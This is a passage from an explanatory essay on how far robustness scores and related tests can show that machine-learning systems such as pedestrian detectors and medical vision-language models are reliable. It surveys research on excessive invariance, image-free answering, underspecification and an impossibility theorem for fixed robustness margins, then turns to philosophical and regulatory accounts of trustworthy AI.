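2. The right answer is the same before and after the change.
3. The original answer was right.
4. The weights match actual use.
5. The score still means the same once developers optimise for it.

Dividing the inputs into cells makes most of these premises explicit, but doesn't remove them. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) list seven assumptions behind a fuller version of the method, and doubt that any equally rigorous method can yet work with weaker ones.

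### Whether the tested changes resemble real ones

Artificial fog is a poor guide to how a model will do in real fog, and the same problem affects other kinds of test. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a Stanford study of more than 500 image models on three tasks: recognising animal species, finding cancer in medical images and classifying land use from satellite photographs. The Stanford team scored each model on five measures:

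- accuracy on data like the training data
- accuracy on slightly different data, such as scans from another hospital
- ability to recognise data too unfamiliar to judge
- calibration of its confidence
- robustness to adversarial changes

Almost every adjustment to the training improved only one measure, and the measures were only weakly correlated with each other. For instance, adding edited copies of the training images affected accuracy on slightly different data but did not clearly improve calibration. CSET concludes that a better score might likewise not improve performance in real use, which nobody measured.

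The best reply comes from the same study. Models that developers had first trained on other data and then adapted to the task generally did better on the measures. Their combined score was more than 10 per cent higher than that of models trained from scratch, though they were slightly less accurate on familiar data. So some improvements carry over from one kind of change to another, and a manufacturer has good reason to start from a pre-trained model. But a buyer who sees only one good score can't tell whether it came from pre-training or from an adjustment that improved only that score.

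Testers can also choose more realistic changes. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* that the usual search for adversarial examples ignores the operational profile, so developers may spend their effort on errors that users will rarely encounter. They propose searching for adversarial examples that are relatively likely to occur in use.

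The method treats small variations within a cell as uniform noise. Dong and colleagues think this is usually reasonable for very small cells, but say the safety case has to justify it.

### When the right answer changes too

A robustness test usually counts an unchanged answer as a success, but this is a mistake if altering the input also changed the right answer. Researchers call a model excessively invariant if it keeps its answer in such cases.

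Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that ordinary networks are commonly insensitive to many changes that should affect their classifications, as well as too sensitive to irrelevant ones. For almost any image in MNIST or ImageNet, they could alter the content that determined its class without changing the network's internal activations.

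Excessive invariance can make a classifier robust. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann et al., 2019) describes a digit classifier that first turns every pixel fully black or fully white. Most pixels in MNIST images are already close to one or the other, so moderate noise has no effect and the classifier is very robust. But this step can also make an image that people read as a 1 identical to another that they read as a 4, and the classifier must then give both the same answer.

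Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, found the problem in a classifier proven to give the dataset's label for 87 per cent of MNIST test digits, even if each pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then altered 100 digits within that limit so that people would read them as different digits. An automated search succeeded for 37 per cent of the digits, and altering them by hand succeeded for 88 per cent. The classifier's labels matched people's for only 60 per cent of the automated images and 12 per cent of the handmade ones. The proof was valid, but it assumed that no change of that size turns one digit into another.

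Models trained to be more robust disagreed with people more often on such images. Even a model trained to resist changes of less than 0.1 did worse on them than one with no such training. Researchers can't easily fix this problem by finding a better measure of distance. If a measure always put two images of the same digit closer together than images of different digits, anyone could classify a new image perfectly by comparing it with one labelled example of each digit. Constructing such a measure is therefore as hard as classifying the digits.

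The most serious objection is that these radii are unusually large. Zhao and colleagues rely on the observation that, in real image collections, half the smallest distance between two images of different classes is about three to seven times the radius that robustness tests normally use, so a change of 8/255 to a photograph of a cat will not produce a photograph of a dog.

This answers the worry for small changes to photographs, but it doesn't justify larger radii. In MNIST the half-distance is 0.369, so the cells Dong and colleagues used, with a radius of 0.3, should be safe by this rule. At the same radius, Tramèr and colleagues still changed people's reading of 21 per cent of digits by automated search and 26 per cent by hand. The rule fails because it measures distances only between images in the collection, and people can recognise many digits that aren't in it. This mistake matters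 a great deal for a proof that covers every point in the cell, but hardly at all for the failure probability under random noise, because random noise almost never produces a recognisable digit.

### Answering without the image

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on multiple-choice medical questions that combine a patient's history with scans or photographs, first with the images and then without them. On questions from the medical journal *JAMA*, GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 86.6 to 82.9 per cent when the images were removed. Dividing the second figure by the first, as testers do to score agents under faults, gives a robustness of 0.96, which is an excellent score.

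Such a result is fine if the history alone is enough for the diagnosis, as it may be for a doctor too. Gu and colleagues therefore picked 175 questions from another journal, *NEJM*, for which clinicians agreed that the image was necessary. GPT-5 got 66 per cent right with the images and 38 per cent without them, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing. It may have remembered published questions or learned which diagnoses are usually the right option. GPT-4o got only 3.4 per cent right without the images, mostly because it refused to answer. This would count as a collapse on a robustness score, although a hospital would want a system to refuse if it hadn't received the scan.

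In another test, Gu and colleagues replaced the images in 40 questions with ones that matched a wrong option, making that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83 to 52 per cent. They acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to interpret, so the fall doesn't prove that the model ignored them. Still, a doctor using the system needs its answer to match what the image shows.

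Newer models behave similarly. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on six sets of questions about images and video. Without the images, the models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy on average, though this share includes answers they would get right by chance. In a separate test with 20 categories of question, all the leading models confidently described details of images they hadn't been given, on average more than 60 per cent of the time. For medical images, the invented findings included heart attacks and skin cancers. If an upload fails, a patient could receive an alarming diagnosis with no sign that the image is missing.

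Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only language model on the text of questions about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it beat every leading model and outscored radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. It would pass any test that adds noise to the X-ray, but it would also give the same answer if a hospital sent it another patient's X-ray by mistake.

### Consistent errors

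A model can also correctly ignore a change to its input but give the wrong answer both before and after it, just as an agent can fail the same task on every run. Zhao and colleagues therefore accept robustness results as support for a reliability claim only if testers compare the model's answers with the correct label.

Comparing every answer with the correct label needs a label for every cell, and most cells contain no labelled example. For an empty cell, Zhao and colleagues run the model on random points and treat its most common answer as correct. The results for their three toy problems suggest that this hides many errors:

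| Toy problem | Error on the test set | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.52% |

Dong and colleagues read the lower figures as a sign that the models are robust. But their method assumes that the data represent actual use, so the error on the test set is also an estimate of the failure probability. The two figures should be close, yet for the sparse data the test error is nearly ten times the method's estimate. Empty cells are the most likely explanation. The method assumes that the model's answer in an empty cell is correct, so if the model is wrong throughout the cell, the method records no failures there. Sparse data leave more cells empty, which is consistent with the gap being largest for those data. The researchers accept that this assumption is a strong one where a model does very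 badly in some region, and suggest paying people to label more examples.

A better response is to measure accuracy separately. Zhao and colleagues summarise their view as reliability = generalisability × robustness, where generalisability is how well the model does on new inputs. If a detector is right on 99 per cent of new images, and stays right on 99.9 per cent of small variations of those, it is right on about 98.9 per cent of inputs overall. The formula is only a rough guide, but it shows why robustness can't make up for missing accuracy data. To claim one failure in 10,000, a manufacturer must first show that the model errs on no more than one new input in 10,000. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes about 30,000 labelled inputs, drawn from actual use, without an error. Millions of noisy copies of 1,000 photographs don't reduce that number, because they give no information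 about how the model does on new photographs.

### Whether the weights match actual use

The detector with three cells would fail more often if the car were sold in a foggier region. If fog at dusk made up 5 per cent of demands instead of 1 per cent, and clear days 86 per cent instead of 90, the failure probability would rise from 1.18 × 10⁻⁴ to about 5.2 × 10⁻⁴, or one in 1,900. The detector and its results in every robustness test would stay the same.

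Developers often can't take the weights from their own data. Dong and colleagues note that developers usually collect training data in balanced amounts, so that the model learns rare categories as well as common ones. The proportions in a balanced dataset therefore differ, by design, from how often each category occurs.

This premise is easier to fix than the others, because recording how often each condition occurs requires no labels. A manufacturer could count foggy evenings from weather records or cars already on the road. It could also publish a range of failure probabilities. If fog at dusk makes up between 0.5 and 5 per cent of demands, the failure probability is between about 0.7 × 10⁻⁴ and 5.2 × 10⁻⁴, and a cautious buyer can use the higher figure.

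A single average hides some of the uncertainty that remains after counting the conditions. When Herd and colleagues combined their detector's results for separate weather and lighting conditions, they got the same 65 per cent detection rate as from pooling all the data, but their measure of uncertainty was 21 times larger. It allowed for the conditions with few examples and for doubt about how often each condition occurs. Labelling errors can also make a rare condition look safer than it is. If software labels some clear-day detections as fog at dawn, they soon outnumber the few real foggy examples.

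Herd and colleagues also warn that their total leaves out any condition nobody thought to list. Suppose one demand in 1,000 involves low sun on a wet road, and the detector fails on half of those. That would add 5 × 10⁻⁴ to the failure probability, more than four times the original total for the three listed cells. Failures can also cluster inside a listed cell, for example among people wearing dark clothes at night.

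### What happens when developers aim for the score

A score that is a fair guide to reliability may become a poor one once developers train models to do well on it. Dong and colleagues describe a possible example in a small wheeled robot that had to recognise traffic signs. Adversarial training made its detector more robust but lowered its average precision, a standard accuracy score for detectors, from 0.98 to about 0.81. They warn that such a large loss may make the robot less reliable overall. Tramèr and colleagues found that training digit classifiers for robustness made them miss more of the changes that mattered.

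Optimising for robustness doesn't always make a system less reliable, however. Dong and colleagues estimated that the same kind of training reduced the probability of failure under noise for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a simulated underwater vehicle. On CIFAR-10 it did so even though the error on unchanged test images rose from 8.5 to 16.3 per cent. Whether the lower accuracy is worth accepting depends on how much noise the system encounters in use, which a robustness score doesn't include.

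CSET interprets the Stanford results more hopefully. An adjustment that improves one measure doesn't necessarily harm the others, so developers could combine several adjustments to improve every measure on the list. This works only if the list is complete, and nobody knows how to show that it is.

Keeping some tests secret is probably a better safeguard. The language model that answered questions about X-rays without seeing them did well because it had trained on published questions with the same hidden patterns as the test. Asadi and colleagues call for private question sets without such patterns. An outside assessor could also keep the exact perturbations secret, telling the manufacturer that the tests will include bad weather and lens faults but not which ones.

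### Equal scores and different behaviour

Training can produce models that score nearly the same on a test but behave differently elsewhere, even when no one tries to game the test. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They compared models that differed only in the random numbers from which training started. The models got nearly the same test scores but behaved differently under stress tests, because the data and the training goal did not determine how a model should behave outside the test set.

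Gu and colleagues found a similar difference between finished products. On the *JAMA* questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 both scored about 84.8 per cent with the images. Without them, Gemini scored 74.9 per cent and o3 scored 82.7 per cent. The models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause, but it does show that models with the same score can use the images quite differently.

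*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) explains why training often fails to settle whether a model uses the image. Developers train these models to minimise a loss, which is a penalty for giving low probability to the right answer. The paper proves that the best model that ignores the image has a higher loss than the best model that uses it, and that the difference equals the information the image adds about the answer once the question is known. This difference is very small when the answer is predictable from the question. Suppose the answer to "Is the heart enlarged?" is "no" for 95 per cent of training X-rays, and a perfect reader would always be right. A model that ignores the X-ray and always gives "no" a probability of 95 per cent has an average loss only 0.29 bits higher than the perfect reader's. If the answers were evenly split, the best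 model that ignores the X-ray would have a loss one bit higher. Ordinary training also contains no blank or mismatched images, so it doesn't penalise confident answers about them.

Ahmed and colleagues then added such images to the training, with the instruction to decline. Across 15 trained versions of ten models, the share of confident answers to blank or wrong images fell from 45–88 per cent to 3–18 per cent. Most of the remaining errors involved a wrong image of the right type, such as another patient's scan. The training also made the models refuse some valid images. When the researchers trained one model four times, changing only the random starting point, the false refusal rate ranged from 3.5 to 25 per cent. The remedy is therefore underspecified too, and a hospital would have to test the particular version it buys.

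### Why failing a test tells more than passing it

Suppose a change to an image leaves the right answer the same. If a detector gives different answers before and after the change, at least one of them must be wrong. So if the answers differ for 2 per cent of images, the detector's error rate, averaged over the original and changed versions, is at least 1 per cent. Calculating this minimum doesn't require labelled images. If the answers never differ, the error rate could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent.

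High sensitivity to harmless changes is therefore strong evidence against relying on a system, while low sensitivity is weak evidence in its favour. The strength of that favourable evidence depends on how many unreliable systems would also pass. For example, if half of 100 detectors are reliable enough for their purpose, and 98 per cent of the reliable ones and 60 per cent of the unreliable ones pass a noise test, then 79 pass and 49 of those are reliable. Passing raises the probability that a detector is reliable from 50 to only 62 per cent. Failing lowers it to about 5 per cent, because only one of the 21 that fail is reliable.

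A failed test is evidence of unreliability only if the tested change leaves the correct answer the same, the scoring is accurate and the change occurs in use. If light haze makes a pedestrian detector miss 2 per cent of the pedestrians it would otherwise find, but haze is present on only one occasion in 1,000, the haze adds 2 × 10⁻⁵ to the failure rate. An error that only an attacker could produce may add nothing to the rate of accidental failures.

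Passing a test is stronger evidence of reliability when unreliable systems are less likely to pass it. Testers can achieve this by including changes that should alter the answer, such as a blank image, another patient's scan or a pedestrian pasted into an empty lane. Adding more noise of the same kind doesn't help, because a system that ignores its input can pass any amount of it. If half the detectors tested are reliable, and the full set of tests passes 90 per cent of the reliable ones but only 10 per cent of the unreliable ones, a detector that passes has a 90 per cent chance of being reliable.

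## Why a fixed robustness margin cannot define trustworthy behaviour

A good score on a robustness test is only evidence that a system is reliable. If a buyer made robustness part of the definition of trustworthy behaviour, a detector's pedestrian reports would count as trustworthy only if every one of them stayed the same under any change to the image within a fixed margin. Hornischer proves that a detector can meet this definition only by reporting a pedestrian in every realistic image or in none, provided that small realistic steps lead from any realistic image to any other.

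### From a pedestrian to an empty road in 52 steps

Suppose the margin is eight brightness steps per pixel value, and a clear photograph shows a person in the lane. The simple fog model used earlier blends every pixel with a grey of brightness 0.8. No pixel value is more than 204 steps from that grey, so 26 equal increases in fog turn the photograph plain grey without any of them changing a pixel value by more than eight steps. If the person then leaves the lane, 26 equal decreases in fog reveal an empty lane.

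1. The detector reports a pedestrian in the first, clear photograph.
2. The report has to survive any change of up to eight steps, so the detector must also report a pedestrian in the second image.
3. The requirement applies to that report too, so the detector must report a pedestrian in the third image, and so on.
4. After 52 steps, it must report a pedestrian on an empty road in clear weather.

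A smaller margin only makes the chain longer. A better measure of distance doesn't help either, because the proof holds for any definition of "similar" that lets chains of similar inputs connect all the realistic ones. Prompts to a language model could form such chains if testers accept rewordings that change the meaning slightly, since many slight changes can add up to a different question.

Hornischer compares the proof to an argument by the philosopher Timothy Williamson about someone who feels cold at dawn and hot at noon. If they could know that they felt cold whenever they did, they would also have to feel cold a millisecond later, and so on until noon.

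### Four principles that can't all hold

Hornischer's main theorem assumes only some basic logic and four principles, given here for the detector. It does not require a distance or a chain, and it leaves "robust" and "trustworthy" undefined.

| Principle | What it requires | Why it looks desirable |
|---|---|---|
| Factivity | If the detector robustly reports a pedestrian in an image, it does report one in that image | Every image is similar to itself |
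| Robustness | If reporting pedestrians is trustworthy behaviour, every such report is robust | Otherwise a small sticker might cancel a report |
| Countermodels | If the detector reports nobody in some image, there is at least one image in which it robustly reports nobody | A clear view of an empty road should be one |
| Moore-closure | If reporting pedestrians is trustworthy, so is being untrickable, which means that the detector either reports a pedestrian already or would not report one in any similar image | An answer of "nobody" means little if a tiny change can reverse it |

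Philosophers often require knowledge to meet a condition like the Robustness principle. Someone who happens to read the right time from a stopped clock doesn't know the time, because they would have been wrong a minute earlier.

The proof adapts one that the logician Frederic Fitch published in 1963. Suppose a statement is true but nobody knows it. Then "this is true and nobody knows it" is also true, but nobody could ever know that, because knowing the first half would make the second half false. So if every truth can be known, every truth is already known. Hornischer replaces "known" with "robust" and "can be" with "is, on some input". For the detector, the argument runs as follows:

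1. Suppose the detector is trickable on some image, so it reports nobody there but would report a pedestrian in a similar image.
2. By Moore-closure, being untrickable is trustworthy behaviour. By Countermodels, there must then be an image A on which the detector is robustly trickable, meaning that it is trickable on A and on every image similar to A.
3. Since it is trickable on A, there is a similar image B in which it reports a pedestrian.
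4. A detector that already reports a pedestrian in B is untrickable on B. But step 2 requires it to be trickable there, which is a contradiction.

So nothing can trick the detector. The Robustness principle adds that no small change can cancel a report. Similar images therefore always get the same answer, which leaves no boundary between "pedestrian" and "nobody". Anyone who wants trustworthy behaviour to have a boundary has to give up at least one of the four principles, however they define robustness.

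### Three readings of robustness

Defining trustworthy behaviour as robust behaviour, with one fixed margin for every input, satisfies all four principles. But it also requires the behaviour to be the same across any group of inputs connected by small steps, which is too strong for most tasks.

A weaker reading requires only that each input have some margin, which may shrink towards zero near the boundary. This allows a boundary but gives up Countermodels, because the detector is trickable only on images exactly at the boundary. The boundary has no thickness, so the detector is not robustly trickable on any image. The choice between the usual distance measures also stops mattering, because an input with some margin under one has some margin under the others.

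However, ordinary networks pass this weaker test automatically. Hornischer's example is a network that estimates the probability that an image shows a stop sign and answers "yes" above 0.9. Suppose it gives an image 0.93. Typical networks are continuous, so the output stays above 0.9 for all inputs within some distance of that image, though the distance may be only a millionth of a brightness step. The same is true of every "yes", whatever the network learned in training. Requiring a minimum useful distance would bring back the fixed margin.

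Under the remaining reading, the tester draws changes at random, with small ones more likely than large ones, and counts a report as robust if its probability of staying the same exceeds a threshold, such as 0.7. Hornischer gives a two-image example with a threshold of 2/3. A random change to image A gives A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4, while a change to B gives A or B with equal probability. A detector that reports a pedestrian only in A does so robustly. Its report of "nobody" in B has only a 1/2 probability of staying the same, so the detector does not robustly report "nobody" in either image, and Countermodels fails again.

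An ordinary detector would probably violate the Robustness principle too. If its boundary is roughly flat and changes in every direction are equally likely, almost half the changes to an image just inside the boundary will cross it, so the detector's report there has little more than a 0.5 probability of staying the same. Grading individual reports by this probability is sensible, but requiring 0.7 for every report has much the same problem as requiring a fixed margin.

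Any threshold below 1 also leads to the lottery paradox. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9 per cent chance of losing. Somebody who accepts every statement that is at least 99 per cent probable will accept that each ticket will lose and also that one will win. Similarly, suppose ten people are crossing the road, and the detector's report of each person has an independent probability of 0.95 of surviving noise. Each report is robust at a threshold of 0.9, but the probability that all ten reports survive is only 0.60. Hornischer suggests borrowing the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's requirement that a belief's high probability stay high as further relevant information arrives. An engineer can more easily avoid the paradox by keeping the probabilities and calculating the relevant one, here the probability of detecting all ten people.

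### A deep limit or a badly put demand

Computer scientists who verify neural networks already took the special case for granted. In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) say that a non-degenerate model clearly can't be robust at every point, because some points will always lie very close to a decision boundary. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) likewise treat errors near the boundary as inevitable in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*.

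Even a perfect observer would fail the fixed-margin test. Someone who has to answer "person" or "nobody" for each of the 53 foggy images will change their answer between two neighbouring images, and no one would call them untrustworthy for that. The special case therefore mostly shows that the fixed-margin requirement was badly formulated, not that AI has a peculiar limit. The general theorem is more informative because it also rules out any subtler definition that keeps all four principles and still allows a boundary.

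One objection is that real classes may be well separated, so that small realistic steps do not connect all inputs. Hornischer accepts that the result is then harmless, since a classifier can give one answer throughout each separate group. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* also cites a 2020 finding that accurate and robust predictors exist for well-separated data. Separation may be a reasonable assumption for a machine that reads a few printed symbols under fixed lighting, but it isn't for road scenes, where fog, dusk and distance all change gradually, even if the photographs in a particular test set are far apart.

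### Abstaining near the boundary

A detector can also answer "can't tell". Leino and colleagues allow two inputs within the margin to get different answers only if at least one of those answers is "can't tell". In the foggy images, the detector could answer "pedestrian" at first, "can't tell" while the fog is thick, and "nobody" once the road is visibly empty. This gives up the Robustness principle, because a small change can still turn "pedestrian" into "can't tell". If no small change were allowed to alter the answer "pedestrian", the chain of images would again force the detector to report a pedestrian on the empty road.

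Their network also gives "can't tell" a score, equal to the second-highest score plus the most that the gap between the top two scores could shrink within the margin. Suppose "pedestrian" scores 5, "nobody" scores 3, and each score can change by at most 2 per unit of distance. Within a margin of 0.4, "pedestrian" can fall by 0.8 and "nobody" can rise by 0.8, so the gap can shrink by 1.6. "Can't tell" therefore scores 4.6, and the network answers "pedestrian". With a margin of 0.6, "can't tell" scores 5.4, so the network answers "can't tell".

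*Playing it Safe* (2019) describes a simpler method, which attacks each input as it arrives and abstains if the attack changes the answer within a set distance. The method is less secure because a failed attack doesn't prove that the margin is large enough.

Abstaining makes a classifier less useful. With a margin of 1.58 in L2 distance, the network built by Leino and colleagues gave a correct and provably robust answer for 63 per cent of handwritten digits, so it abstained or was wrong on the other 37 per cent. At the extreme, *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) points out that a classifier that always abstains makes no errors under attack but is useless on normal inputs. A car also has to do something when its detector abstains. If it can only brake fully or not at all, the sharp boundary reappears in the brake controller. Like a careful driver, the car can avoid a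 sudden switch by slowing down gradually as the view gets worse.

### Exempting uncertain answers

Other researchers keep the two answers but exempt low-confidence answers from the robustness requirement, which also gives up the Robustness principle near the boundary. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) defines robustness this way, on the assumption that a good network has low confidence there. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen calculate the lowest confidence above which a given change can never alter the answer. For one digit classifier, they found the exact confidence above which blackening a small square in the middle of the image can't turn a 2 into a 3. Their guarantee covers every possible image, including meaningless noise, because nobody has a formal description of the meaningful ones.

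Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, found that the 2024 definition could reject networks that seem secure. They require a network to give two similar inputs the same answer only if it is confident about both, and suggest sending uncertain cases to a person. Their verifier handles networks with a layer of 500 neurons, whereas the earlier method managed about 15 neurons. Verifiers that check one image at a time can handle far larger networks. Exempting uncertain cases also relies on the network's confidence being low when it should be, and a detector trained without examples of fallen pedestrians may be confidently wrong about one.

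### Changing what counts as similar

Hornischer suggests keeping a margin that varies with the input but measuring it by human judgements of similarity instead of pixel distance. *Robust Classification in ML* (Pichler and Tagliaferri, 2026) develops this idea in response to the theorem. A person marks the clear examples of each class, and only those have to be robust. In the paper's illustration, a classifier labels five images as an 8, three of them clear and two borderline. The three clear images form a region in which the label counts as robust. Continuous networks are then not all automatically robust, but the Robustness principle no longer applies to borderline cases.

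The approach is limited because it relies on the person's marks to decide which images belong together. For new images, Pichler and Tagliaferri propose training a classifier to recognise the clear cases, so the guarantee depends on another learned model. They do not measure how robust a classification is, and leave that to later work.

One can also reject Moore-closure. Fan (2026), in *Taming Fitch's and Humberstone's Paradoxes*, blocks Fitch's original argument by denying that joining two propositions with "and" or "or" always gives another proposition that people can grasp. The equivalent for the detector is to deny that being untrickable must itself be trustworthy behaviour. This would block the general proof, but a fixed margin would still fail, because the argument from the chain of foggy images doesn't use Moore-closure.

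### What a developer can report and a regulator can require

Developers can still measure or bound the margin for each test image and report how the margins are distributed. The average margin, which Hornischer mentions as a possible replacement for a single fixed margin, can be high even when some images have almost no margin. If nine images in ten have a margin of 10 brightness steps and the tenth has a margin of 0.1, the average is about 9. Developers can give more useful information by reporting the share of images whose margin exceeds each of several sizes, separately for clear days, fog and night. They can report failure probabilities under random noise in the same way.

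A regulator can also require a fixed margin for a list of clear cases, such as an adult 20 metres away in daylight and the same road with nobody on it. Leino and colleagues prove that two inputs with different answers can both have a given margin only if they are more than twice that margin apart. With a margin of eight brightness steps, the images with and without the person must differ by more than 16 steps in at least one pixel value. Adding an adult in daylight easily changes the image that much, but adding a child in a dark coat in front of a dark hedge at dusk may not, and then no detector could meet the requirement for both images.

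## Whether trustworthiness can be expressed as one score

A buyer might still want one trustworthiness score that combines robustness with other measurements, even if no fixed robustness margin can define trustworthy behaviour. Whether such a score makes sense depends partly on what trustworthiness is, and writers on AI disagree about that.

### A tested success rate

The simplest view is that a system is trustworthy for a purpose if tests show that it does the job reliably. This view has roots in reliabilism, Alvin Goldman's 1979 theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that is likely to produce true beliefs. *Prior to Trust*, by Petrolo, Kubyshkina and Primiero, gives a version in which a system is trustworthy for a given output if, over enough trials, that output occurs about as often as the user expects. A tester can check this without understanding the network's weights.

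If trustworthiness meant only behaving as the user expects, a detector that misses 30 per cent of pedestrians would count as trustworthy to a user who expected that miss rate. Petrolo and colleagues avoid this by taking the expected behaviour from a model of how the system ought to behave, so someone has to decide what behaviour is desirable before trustworthiness can be measured.

A success rate can also mislead. If 2 per cent of patients have a disease, a model that never reports the disease is right for 98 per cent of patients. But it misses every patient who is ill, and testers can measure that just as easily, so the misleading rate is a reason to define failure better.

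### Being in a position to know

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that a system is trustworthy only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct. Suppose a hospital trains a model to detect Covid using X-rays of infected patients from one collection and of uninfected patients from another. The model partly learns to tell the collections apart, for example by the space above the patient's shoulders. It may usually be right, but partly for a reason unrelated to the disease.

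Vandenburgh compares this to a court case about a bus crash. The court shouldn't hold a company liable only because it runs 80 per cent of the city's buses. Blaming that company would be right four times in five, but the percentage has no direct connection to this crash.

On this view, knowledge has to be safe, which here means that the belief could not easily have been wrong, rather than safe in the engineering sense. A belief based on a stopped clock is unsafe. For a diagnosis to be safe, the model's output must also be true in similar situations where it gives the same output. Pixel distance measures this similarity as poorly as it does for road scenes, since most of the pixels might change if the patient stood a few centimetres to the left. No pixels would change if a hacker had replaced a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of this one, but that is a remote possibility. A certificate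 for small pixel changes therefore covers the wrong set of situations.

Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, argues that systems that generate text and images fail the same condition. A parachute that opens on 99 per cent of jumps but nearly fails every time is statistically reliable, but nobody should trust it. Similarly, someone who concludes from the odds that their lottery ticket has lost is almost certainly right but doesn't know that it has lost, whereas someone who reads the result in a respected newspaper does. In Pritchard's view, generative AI is usually accurate but could easily be wrong, because it produces plausible answers without regard to whether they are true. Users can still gain knowledge with its help if they check the answers independently.

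These examples are less convincing with different numbers. A parachute that fails once in 100 jumps is far too unreliable, and engineers can measure how close it comes to failing in the other 99. If a ticket wins once in 50 million draws and the newspaper misprints the result once in a million, the person who relied on the odds is less likely to be wrong than the person who relied on the newspaper. A court may have good reasons to demand knowledge, but a manufacturer choosing between two braking systems should usually prefer the one that fails less often. Pritchard also gives no error rates and treats all generative AI alike, although a model may be far more accurate on some kinds of question than on others.

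Testers can measure much of what Vandenburgh asks for. A model that labels both Covid and SARS as Covid is right 99 per cent of the time in a hospital with 100 Covid patients and one SARS patient, but only 67 per cent of the time if there are 50 SARS patients. On Vandenburgh's account, even the correct diagnoses in the second case are unsafe, because each patient could easily have had SARS. Testers could detect the same problem by calculating the failure rate for that hospital's own patients. The account also does not require a model to resist every attack. People who would mistake a mule painted with stripes for a zebra can still know that a real zebra is one, provided that there are unlikely to be painted mules nearby.

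A success rate doesn't show why a model succeeds. That matters most when a system is used somewhere nobody has tested it. The hospital's Covid model may fail as soon as a technician positions patients differently, and knowing what the model relies on may be the only way to foresee that failure.

### Whether a machine can be trusted at all

Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, doubt that "trustworthy AI" is a sensible goal. If trusting someone means presuming that they have goodwill or will trust you in return, then present-day AI can't be trusted in that sense. On another account, trust is an unquestioning attitude, like that of a climber who stops thinking about the rope. People could trust AI in this way, but encouraging them to do so would be irresponsible because they should keep checking what these systems do.

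Pritchard adds that a trustworthy informant has to believe what they tell you. A teacher who explains evolution well but privately rejects it gives accurate lessons, yet the pupils would feel betrayed if they found out. On this view, generative AI has no beliefs, though some researchers disagree.

Al, in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, also opposes applying the word to AI, but acknowledges the objection that people trust other non-human things, such as animals and institutions. The best reply to this opposition is probably Pritchard's distinction between trusting persons and trusting objects, since a parachute that fails disappoints people but doesn't betray them. ISO/IEC's definition of trustworthiness requires a system to meet expectations verifiably, which involves only the kind of trust people place in objects. The term is therefore coherent, although it may encourage users to expect goodwill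 from a product. Starke and Ienca, in *Misplaced Trust and Distrust*, report that sceptics also worry that companies will use talk of trust to look ethical.

Rathkopf and Heinrichs also object that a count of errors doesn't show what the errors are like. This objection applies even if trustworthiness only means giving people good reason to believe an output. Suppose a medical AI is right in 990 cases out of 1,000 and an oncologist in 950. The AI has the better record, but its mistakes may be what Rathkopf and Heinrichs call strange errors. These are wildly wrong, such as diagnosing a brain tumour as meningitis, and result from details that people wouldn't notice or would think irrelevant.

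Vandenburgh replies that people make strange errors too, and that what matters is how likely such errors are. Severity also matters, and a score can include it. The AI makes 10 errors to the oncologist's 50. If an AI error does four times as much harm on average as one of the oncologist's, the AI does less harm overall (40 units against 50), but if it does six times as much, the AI does more (60 against 50). Strange errors are hard to anticipate, so nobody can be very sure which multiple is right.

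### Trustworthiness as acceptable risk

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, and one of its aims is to promote trustworthy AI. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, analysed the 2021 proposal and found that it treated a system as trustworthy if its risks were acceptable. A high-risk system had to pass an assessment before sale, and any remaining risk had to be acceptable. This approach is appealing in practice because no system is free of risk and a regulator has to decide how much to accept.

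Laux and colleagues object that deciding whether a risk is acceptable is a value judgement, which the proposal left mostly to developers. An expert can estimate that a scanner will miss one tumour in 500, but a patient and the company selling the scanner may disagree about whether that is acceptable. They also argue that trustworthiness has to be maintained over time, through controls, communication and accountability, so a label awarded before sale can't establish it.

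In *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment*, Ho and Caals (2024) defend the version of the Act that the European Parliament approved. They describe its requirements as proxies of trustworthiness within a wider system of developers, users and public authorities. The proxies vary with the level of risk, and trials of new systems need different ones. This partly answers the complaint about a one-off label, but it doesn't settle whose judgement of acceptability should count, which can't be settled by measuring the system.

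### Construct validity

Psychologists have long had to measure things they can't observe directly, such as personality. They call the property a construct, and a test has construct validity to the extent that it measures the construct it is named after. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, applied the idea to computer systems and divided it into seven components. Here they are for a robustness score:

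| Component | Question | How a robustness score could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Does the score look like a plausible measure? | It records how fast the detector runs in fog |
| Content validity | Does it cover everything relevant? | It includes noise and blur but no failed sensors |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other measures of the same thing? | Models that resist artificial corruption do little better on new photographs |
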